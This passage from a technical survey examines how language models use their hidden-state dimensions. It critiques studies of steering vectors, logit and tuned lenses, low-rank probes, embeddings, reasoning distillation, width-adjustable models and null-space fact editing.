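where the matrix J, the Jacobian, contains the sensitivity of every logit to every entry of h. Suppose a vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ change the logits equally. Any multiple of v₀ works too.

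In a model that uses LayerNorm, a steering vector is never unique, because LayerNorm completely removes anything added equally to all d entries. Llama and Qwen, the models in the experiments, use RMSNorm, which does not guarantee that any direction can be added without changing the output. J has one row for each vocabulary token and only d columns, so its rank can be as high as d, in which case no suitable v₀ exists. The same v₀ must also work for every prompt, although J changes between prompts.

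Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore need evidence that J has low rank. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 200 prompts and counted how many singular values of the activation covariance were above 0.01. They found 57 to 63 for Llama, which has a width of 4,096, and 116 to 139 for Qwen, which has a width of 2,048. They treat the remaining directions as having no effect on the output.

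The sample size limits this measurement, as it did in earlier examples. Two hundred prompts span at most 199 directions after centring, so the method would classify at least 95 percent of Llama's directions and 90 percent of Qwen's as inactive regardless of how the models use them. (The paper's own figures, 94 and 86 percent, are below these minimums, apparently because Venkatesh and Kurapath divided by 1,000 instead of the width.) A more fundamental problem is that the method measures how much activations vary between prompts, but the argument depends on how sensitive the output is to each direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the output is insensitive to the low-variance directions.

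*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* comes closer to measuring the Jacobian. It changes the gradient calculation so that the resulting Jacobian nearly reproduces the model's prediction for a given input, and finds that a few singular directions dominate it. But this altered Jacobian describes how the input produces the prediction, not how a small change to the input would affect it. It is also specific to one input, and directions that are inactive for one input may be active for another.

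### What the steering experiments show

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they added a random perpendicular vector of length one to the steering vector and used classifiers to score the trait in the model's outputs. They measured differences in the scores with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

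The random vector may have been too small to matter. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a steering vector v by less than 6 degrees if v has length 10, but by 45 degrees if v has length 1. The paper does not report the lengths of its steering vectors, so we cannot tell how much the test changed them.

Even a longer random vector might leave the trait score unchanged because little of its length lies along the directions that affect the trait. If formality depends on exactly one direction in a stream of width 4,096, a random vector has only about 1/64 of its length along that direction. Adding it would hardly affect formality, even if it changed many other properties of the text. A test of one trait therefore cannot show that two vectors have the same effect on the output.

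A test on the logits avoids this problem, and its results count against the claim. The test added a perpendicular vector as long as v. If most directions had no effect, that vector should have moved the logits much less than v did. But it moved them 85 to 105 percent as far as v did in Qwen, depending on the trait, and 54 to 84 percent as far in Llama.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that adding a perpendicular vector to v changed the logits 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. Geometry alone would give a ratio below 1, because replacing v removes one vector and adds another nearly perpendicular to it, making the total change about √2 times as long as the addition alone. If the logits responded equally to all directions, the ratio would be about 0.71, and in Qwen it was 0.67 to 0.73. The ratios were lower in Llama because v itself had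 a larger effect there. Combining the two separate logit shifts by Pythagoras' theorem predicts the effect of replacement to within 15 percent for every trait in both models.

Another experiment compared the average-difference vector with the first principal component (PC1) of the hidden states for the same prompts. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but gave similar scores (Cohen's d = 0.19). Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that very different vectors can have equivalent effects. A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed the score much. If the average-difference vector raised it, PC1, which points partly the opposite way, would need some other component to compensate.

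To rule that out, we would need to know how much each vector changed behaviour compared with no steering. If steering moves a score by a Cohen's d of only 0.15, a vector that does nothing also counts as equivalent under the 0.2 threshold. The paper plots scores at several steering strengths, including zero, and reports that steering works, but it gives no effect size for that comparison. In a separate test, the original and altered vectors differed by a Cohen's d of up to about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on prompts of the kind used to find the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these differences to noisy classifiers, but extra noise raises the standard deviation and would normally make Cohen's d smaller.

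The paper seems to have no published reply yet. Its basic warning is sound, because a change in behaviour does not identify a unique direction, but the experiments don't establish that most of the stream has no effect on the output. A stronger test would compute J for many varied prompts, find directions that barely affect the logits on any of them, and add long vectors along those directions.

### Why the plain read-out misses much of the state

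A lens decodes an intermediate hidden state into vocabulary tokens. The simplest version, the logit lens, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the state as if no layers remained. This gives a list of likely tokens at each layer, which can show how a prediction forms.

The logit lens often fails in the middle layers. These layers may use a rotated set of directions, an explanation that *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) attributes to the inventors of the tuned lens. Suppose an early layer represents "Paris" along (1, 0), and a later block moves it to (0, 1), where the unembedding reads it. The logit lens does not detect "Paris" at the early layer. Before the unembedding, a tuned lens applies a matrix and an offset, trained separately for each layer, that can learn to swap the two coordinates. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) similarly reports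 that the residual stream reaches token coordinates only very late.

Besides rotation, a lens can miss information because some of what a layer writes is for later blocks or later tokens rather than the current prediction, as the earlier experiments with altered geometry suggested. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) warns that its read-out cannot detect computation in directions perpendicular to the vocabulary vectors. Strictly, few or no directions are perpendicular to all of them, because a large vocabulary usually spans the whole stream. But researchers normally look only at the highest-scoring tokens, so they can miss information that slightly changes thousands of logits without bringing a relevant word to the top.

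The gap between what probes can recover and what a model writes can be large. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, asked Qwen3-8B to count how many times a kind of item appeared in a passage. Linear probes explained more than 99 percent of the variance in the count at most of the layers tested, but the model wrote the correct number only 7 percent of the time. Under the logit lens at the last layer, the correct digit typically ranked about 55,000th of about 152,000 tokens.

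The directions that encoded the count had cosine similarities of at most 0.032 with the unembedding vectors of the digits. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have similarities of about 0.016, so the count directions were about as unaligned with the digit vectors as chance would predict. Garcia concludes that the model represents the count in a form that the output layer cannot decode.

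The digits' unembedding vectors are only part of the problem. Retraining these vectors for nine digits raised accuracy from 14 to 61 percent when the choice was limited to digits, but the model still never answered correctly when it generated text freely. Small changes to the attention blocks raised accuracy in free generation to 83 percent. In the layer-by-layer test, the probes read a hidden state that the researcher had averaged over all mentions of the item, while the model has to answer from the hidden state at the last token. Much of the difficulty may therefore lie in moving the count to that position.

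### A rank-64 translator

A tuned lens for one layer has a matrix of d² numbers, or nearly 17 million for a width of 4,096. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, replaced it with a much smaller translator,

h′ = h + BAh + b,

where A has r rows and d columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The learned change BA therefore has rank at most r. In GPT-2, with a width of 768, r = 64 requires a sixth as many matrix entries as the full version.

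The full and rank-64 translators were both trained to match the model's final predictions. At the last layer tested, the rank-64 translator's output divergence was within 7 percent of the full translator's. Training the full translator first and then truncating it to rank 64 raised the divergence by 54 percent. Projecting the full translator onto a random 64-dimensional subspace raised it more than tenfold.

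The full translator's learned change is not low-rank, since its best rank-64 approximation kept only 59 percent of its squared size. Truncation keeps the largest parts of the change, whether or not they affect predictions. A translator trained at rank 64 can instead use all 64 directions where they help most, and ignore directions along which hidden states hardly vary or to which the output is insensitive. Squared size is a poor guide to which directions affect predictions, just as variance was when researchers deleted directions from the stream.

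Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni (2026), in *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability*, also trained low-rank lenses, on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their lenses used less than 5 percent of the usual parameters and stayed close to the models' final outputs. They concluded from the spectra of full lenses that the required maps are inherently low-rank, which conflicts with the GPT-2 result. The two studies used different models, but both found that a low-rank translator can work.

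The 7 percent gap is within the normal variation between training seeds, since the full translator's own divergence at that layer ranged from 0.039 to 0.049 across three seeds. The figure also comes from a late layer, and late layers are the easiest to translate. Averaged over all 12 layers, the rank-64 translator's divergence was about 10 percent higher than the full one's, and at the first layer the two lenses agreed on the most likely token only 57 percent of the time.

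The translator adds a rank-64 change to h, so all 768 dimensions still reach the unembedding, and the result does not show that the prediction occupies 64 dimensions. With r = 0 and no offset, the translator would be the ordinary logit lens, which also reads the whole state. The rank describes how much correction the hidden state needs and is only weak evidence of how many of its dimensions carry the prediction.

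### What a successful low-rank probe shows

A probe that first reduces the hidden state to r directions is a better test, because the classifier receives only those directions. If the probe succeeds on new examples, those r directions are enough to decode the property, though it may also be present in many others.

Suppose a property takes the value +1 or −1 and shifts each of 4,096 coordinates up or down by 0.1 to match, while independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects every coordinate. Each coordinate alone predicts the property only weakly, but the average of any 256 coordinates is a one-dimensional probe with an accuracy of about 95 percent, because averaging reduces the noise to 1/16. The coordinates divide into 16 such groups, which give 16 perpendicular directions that work equally well. A researcher who found one of these directions and called it the location of the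 property would overlook the other 15.

A low r for one property is also weak evidence about the total number of dimensions in use, because the model can represent other properties along other directions. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models an image and asked a yes-or-no question about one object. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered almost every tested attribute with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours and number of background objects that the question did not mention. The logits for "Yes" and "No" mainly contained information that affected the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image. Most of what the probes found was therefore unnecessary for that answer, though the model might have needed it for a follow-up question.

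Information can also be easy to read in a place where changing it does little good. Pettyjohn and colleagues used their lenses to look for toxic words in different parts of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then subtracted a toxicity direction from each part. Subtracting the direction from the outputs of feed-forward blocks reduced toxic text the most, even though the lenses showed the least toxicity there. The inputs of the same blocks scored high under the lenses, but subtracting the direction there made the text more toxic.

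A probe at one token cannot establish that the model uses the same information at another token, even in the same layer. *MicroLens* (2026) examined questions whose answers depend on a city's state or country. This location was readable at the city's token as early as layer 7, and swapping it there could redirect the answer 92 to 98 percent of the time. But the model did not use the location information at the position where it gave its answer.

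## Reusing hidden states in other tasks and smaller models

Hidden states are also useful for purposes other than the model's own predictions. Engineers use them to compare texts, adapt them to other kinds of data, and train smaller models to imitate them. Low-dimensional structure can make this easier, but a method can succeed with a few directions even if the original model uses the others too.

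### Hidden states as text embeddings

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text. Search engines, for example, can use embeddings to compare a query with millions of documents. A simple way to make one is mean pooling, which averages the hidden states of all the tokens at one layer. Programs usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, so the dominant directions described earlier can hide differences in meaning.

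Suppose an embedding has three entries. The first is always 10. The second is 3 for long texts and −3 for short ones, and the third is 1 for texts about cooking and −1 for texts about football. A long cooking text is then (10, 3, 1). The table shows its cosine similarity to three other texts, assuming all four kinds are equally common.

| Processing | Short, cooking | Long, football | Short, football |
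|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Mean subtracted | −0.80 | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| Mean and PC1 removed | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Whitened | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

Without processing, all the texts look alike. Subtracting the mean, (10, 0, 0), spreads the similarities out, but the long football text still looks closest because length accounts for 90 percent of the variance. Removing PC1 deletes length and leaves only the subject. This works because PC1 was irrelevant to the comparison. If the texts had varied most in subject, removing PC1 would have deleted the subject instead.

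Whitening rescales the centred embeddings so that every direction has a variance of 1:

h′ = C^(−1/2)(h − m),

where m is the mean and C is the covariance matrix. In the example, it divides the second entry by 3, so length and subject count equally. Whitening also raises the participation ratio to its maximum without adding any information, since we can reverse it exactly. The drawback is that it amplifies noise. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 grows a hundredfold, along with any errors in it. Estimating C for a width of 4,096 also takes more than 4,096 texts, because with fewer, some variances are zero and the formula fails.

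### Which layers give the best embeddings

Hidden states reused in other tasks usually come from the last layer, although that layer is specialised for predicting the next token. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) compared the layers of three small models and found that the best intermediate layer beat the last one by at least 2 percent in average accuracy. *Layer by Layer* (2025) extended the comparison to several architectures and 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, with the same result. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger models and found that performance peaked between 25 and 75 percent of the way through the network.

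Newer results are less uniform. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scores on most kinds of task rose through the early layers, dipped in the middle and recovered in the later layers. Scores usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the final one.

The choice of pooling method may explain some of the disagreement. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, tested 25 models, most of them relatives of BERT with fewer than 600 million parameters. With mean pooling, the best layer was in the first third of the network in 61 percent of runs. When they used the hidden state of a special summary token, the best layer was in the last third in 67 percent of runs.

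Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that middle layers embed well because their hidden states are compressed, which discards irrelevant detail. Their evidence is that good embeddings and low effective dimension occur at similar depths. But the low dimension comes mostly from one extremely long hidden state at the first token. In a text of 100 tokens, a first hidden state 1,000 times as long as the others contributes at least ten times as much to the average as all the others together. Because this state is nearly the same in every text, it acts like the constant 10 in the example and should make raw cosine similarity worse. Removing the massive activation, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did in other experiments, and measuring the embeddings again would test their explanation directly.

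Batra and colleagues tested whether the spectrum can identify the best layer without labelled examples. The table shows the average change in score, in percentage points, compared with always using the last layer, across 383 evaluations of BERT-style models.

| Layer chosen | Change |
|---|---|
| Best layer, found with labels | +3.00 |
| Highest combined index | +1.20 |
| Highest effective rank on singular values | +0.45 |
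| Highest participation ratio | −0.71 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension (TwoNN) | −0.90 |
| Highest IsoScore | −2.07 |

The combined index adds effective rank to measures of the spectrum's shape, intrinsic dimension and a preference for layers about 80 percent of the way through the model. Without the effective-rank term, the index's gain fell to zero. A broad spectrum was therefore a weak sign of a good layer, but the compression explanation predicts the opposite. However, these models differ from those of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, and the index gained only 0.11 points on models that generate text.

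These results call for caution because IsoScore is a rescaled participation ratio, so within one model both measures should lead to the same choice of layer. That they gave different results suggests that Batra and colleagues prepared the hidden states differently for each, perhaps by subtracting the mean for only one.

### From text to time series

Hidden states learned from text can also help with other data. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* adapted Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series, which are sequences of measurements. It divided the range of values into 1,024 bins and assigned each to one of the first 1,024 entries in the model's vocabulary. A model with random initial weights needed 6.8 times as many training steps to match the pretrained one.

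They computed effective rank from variances, after subtracting the mean and excluding the first position. Averaged over the 28 layers, it fell from about 50 to 27 on time series, although it rose in the middle layers (roughly layers 8 to 17). In the randomly initialised model, it collapsed in every layer, and the average fell from about 440 to 10.

On ordinary text, the adapted model's effective rank fell much further, from about 165 to 25. Its perplexity also rose, so it had lost some of its ability to process text as well as variance. Part of the damage may have occurred because the new training gave other meanings to the first vocabulary entries, which in vocabularies of this kind usually stand for single characters and very common word fragments.

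The training data contained no text, so training did not favor keeping directions used only for text. The loss therefore does not show that 1,024 dimensions are too few for both kinds of data. Training on a mixture of the two would test whether they are.

### Distilling reasoning into a few directions

Language models often solve maths problems better if they write out their reasoning first, but this takes time. In *LoRi*, Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) trained student models to replace the written reasoning with five internal steps that produce no text. The students learn from a teacher model that writes out its reasoning. The researchers used 128 problems to find the 256 leading directions of the teacher's hidden states and eight leading combinations of its layers. They then trained the students to match the mean and second moments of the teacher's hidden states within this subspace.

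The student version of Llama-3.1-8B solved 79 percent of GSM8K problems, compared with 77 percent for a model that wrote out its reasoning and 40 percent for one trained to answer immediately. It was about five times as fast as the model that wrote out its reasoning. On a harder version of the test, the student solved 26 percent and the model that wrote out its reasoning solved 34 percent.

These results do not show that reasoning needs only 256 directions, because the student keeps its full width and the ablations do not vary the number of directions. They vary the number of steps, the number of examples and one term of the loss. The student also cannot copy all of the teacher's variation on a given problem, because the second-moment matrix of five vectors has rank at most 5.

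Solgi and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning on code changed the spectrum of Llama-3.2-1B, which has a width of 2,048. They stacked the hidden states of every reasoning token at every layer into one matrix and counted how many directions account for a given share of its total squared length.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Directions for 95% | 293 | 85 |
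| Directions for 99% | 615 | 206 |
| Accuracy on KodCode, the source of the training data | 15.5% | 32.5% |
| Accuracy on HumanEval, another coding test | 21.3% | 35.4% |

Like tailcalled's figure for Llama-3-8B, the count of 85 combines all the layers, and the later ones dominate it if hidden states grow in norm with depth. Shorter or more repetitive reasoning would also lower the count, so the model may just have learned a more uniform style. A version fine-tuned to write code without reasoning beforehand reached 41.2 percent on KodCode, so the narrower spectrum is not a sign of the best training method.

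### Models with an adjustable width

SliceGPT permanently deletes low-variance directions, so an engineer needs a separate model for each width. *IrekoGPT* (Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the directions, sorted by variance, and lets the user choose how many to use each time the model runs. A phone could then switch to a narrower version when its battery is low.

Each layer's directions depend on the output of earlier layers, and that output changes with the model's width. Moriello and colleagues therefore calibrate each layer on hidden states from four versions of the model, with 100, 90, 80 and 70 percent of the full width. They also adjust one weight matrix in each attention block so that its output in the narrower versions stays close to the full model's.

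The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2. Bracketed figures are for the original model in the top row and for separate SliceGPT models in the other rows.

| Directions left out | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.51 (5.47) | 6.41 (6.24) | 9.88 (9.75) | 17.03 (16.71) |
| 10% | 6.07 (5.93) | 8.27 (8.05) | 12.83 (12.69) | 18.82 (18.51) |
| 20% | 7.06 (6.82) | 11.64 (11.29) | 15.89 (16.36) | 21.81 (20.42) |
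| 30% | 8.80 (8.52) | 18.91 (19.41) | 20.41 (23.31) | 26.68 (23.39) |

One adjustable model does nearly as well as a separate model for each width, and sometimes better. In Llama-3.2-1B with 30 percent of directions left out, the adjustable model lowers perplexity from 23.31 to 20.41 with the same number of directions. Some of the damage from deletion therefore comes from weights that no longer suit their input, not from the missing directions themselves.

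Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same width, but removing 10 percent of the directions raises perplexity by 10 percent in Llama-2 and 29 percent in Llama-3.1. Meta trained Llama-3.1 on roughly seven times as much text, so it may use more of its directions. Both increases are probably underestimates, as in the original SliceGPT results, because the calibration and test texts come from the same collection.

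### Writing new facts into barely used directions

Null-space editing is meant to change facts stored in a model by using directions that existing inputs hardly occupy. These directions are inside the feed-forward block, not in the residual stream. The block's last step multiplies a vector of intermediate activations, the key k, by a matrix W and adds the result to the stream. In this account, the key for "The capital of France is" encodes the subject and the relation, and Wk encodes the answer. An edit adds a matrix Δ to W so that this key produces a different answer.

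Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, set out the condition for preserving old behaviour. If the columns of K₀ are the keys of the facts to keep, the edit must satisfy

ΔK₀ = 0, so that (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀.

They estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts taken from Wikipedia, find the directions that these keys do not use, and restrict Δ to them.

For example, suppose keys have two entries and all the old keys are (1, 0). The new fact's key is (1, 1), and the edit adds r times the key's second entry to the output. The new fact's output then changes by r, while the old outputs stay the same. But if an old key is really (1, 0.01), each edit shifts its output by 0.01r, and 100 such edits shift it by r.

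In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) found this kind of leakage in practice. The sampled keys usually occupy every direction to some extent, so no direction satisfies the condition exactly, and AlphaEdit treats directions with very small eigenvalues as unused. Over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, its disturbance to the sampled facts kept growing and often exceeded that of MEMIT, an older method without the constraint. BetaEdit adds a penalty on this disturbance and regularly recalculates the unused directions to protect earlier edits too. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer after successive single edits.

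| Edits | Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B, BetaEdit | GPT-J, AlphaEdit | GPT-J, BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97.3% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 89.0% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 73.2% | 82.6% | 86.0% |

Even with BetaEdit, Llama's accuracy on related facts that the edits should not have changed fell from 21.8 percent before editing to 10.2 percent after 10,000 edits.

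Other studies disagree about when AlphaEdit fails. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made edits in batches of 100 and found stable results up to 3,000 edits. At 5,000, GPT-2 XL ranked the new answer above the old one only 49 percent of the time, about chance level. Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, report 97 percent for the same model and number of edits, made in ten batches of 500. Differences in batch size or implementation could explain the gap. Suresh and Hariharan's results for GPT-J fell to 48 percent at 5,000 edits but returned to 98 percent at 10,000. They leave open whether this recovery is real.

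Combining edits can also break the condition. When Sugawara and Okada used an existing method to merge edits that several organisations had made separately, up to 14 percent of the merged update's norm fell outside the permitted directions. Weights matched to the constraint fixed this. Other variants include *EvoEdit* (2025), which realigns the permitted directions as edits accumulate, and *LOKI* (2026), which derives them from the model's weights and so needs no sample of old facts.

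Even if the condition held exactly, it would protect only the sampled keys and weighted combinations of them. For any other key k, the edit shifts the output by Δk. In the example, a single edit changes the output for the key (0, 1) by the full r. Computer code or a request that the model should refuse could produce such keys, because a sample of Wikipedia facts may not include anything similar.

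Tests on other tasks are consistent with this risk. Suresh and Hariharan found that Llama-3-8B's score on BoolQ, a reading test, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1 within 10,000 edits, and its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000. However, leakage on the sampled facts could have caused the same damage. Comparing the size of Δk for texts inside and outside the sample would separate the two causes.
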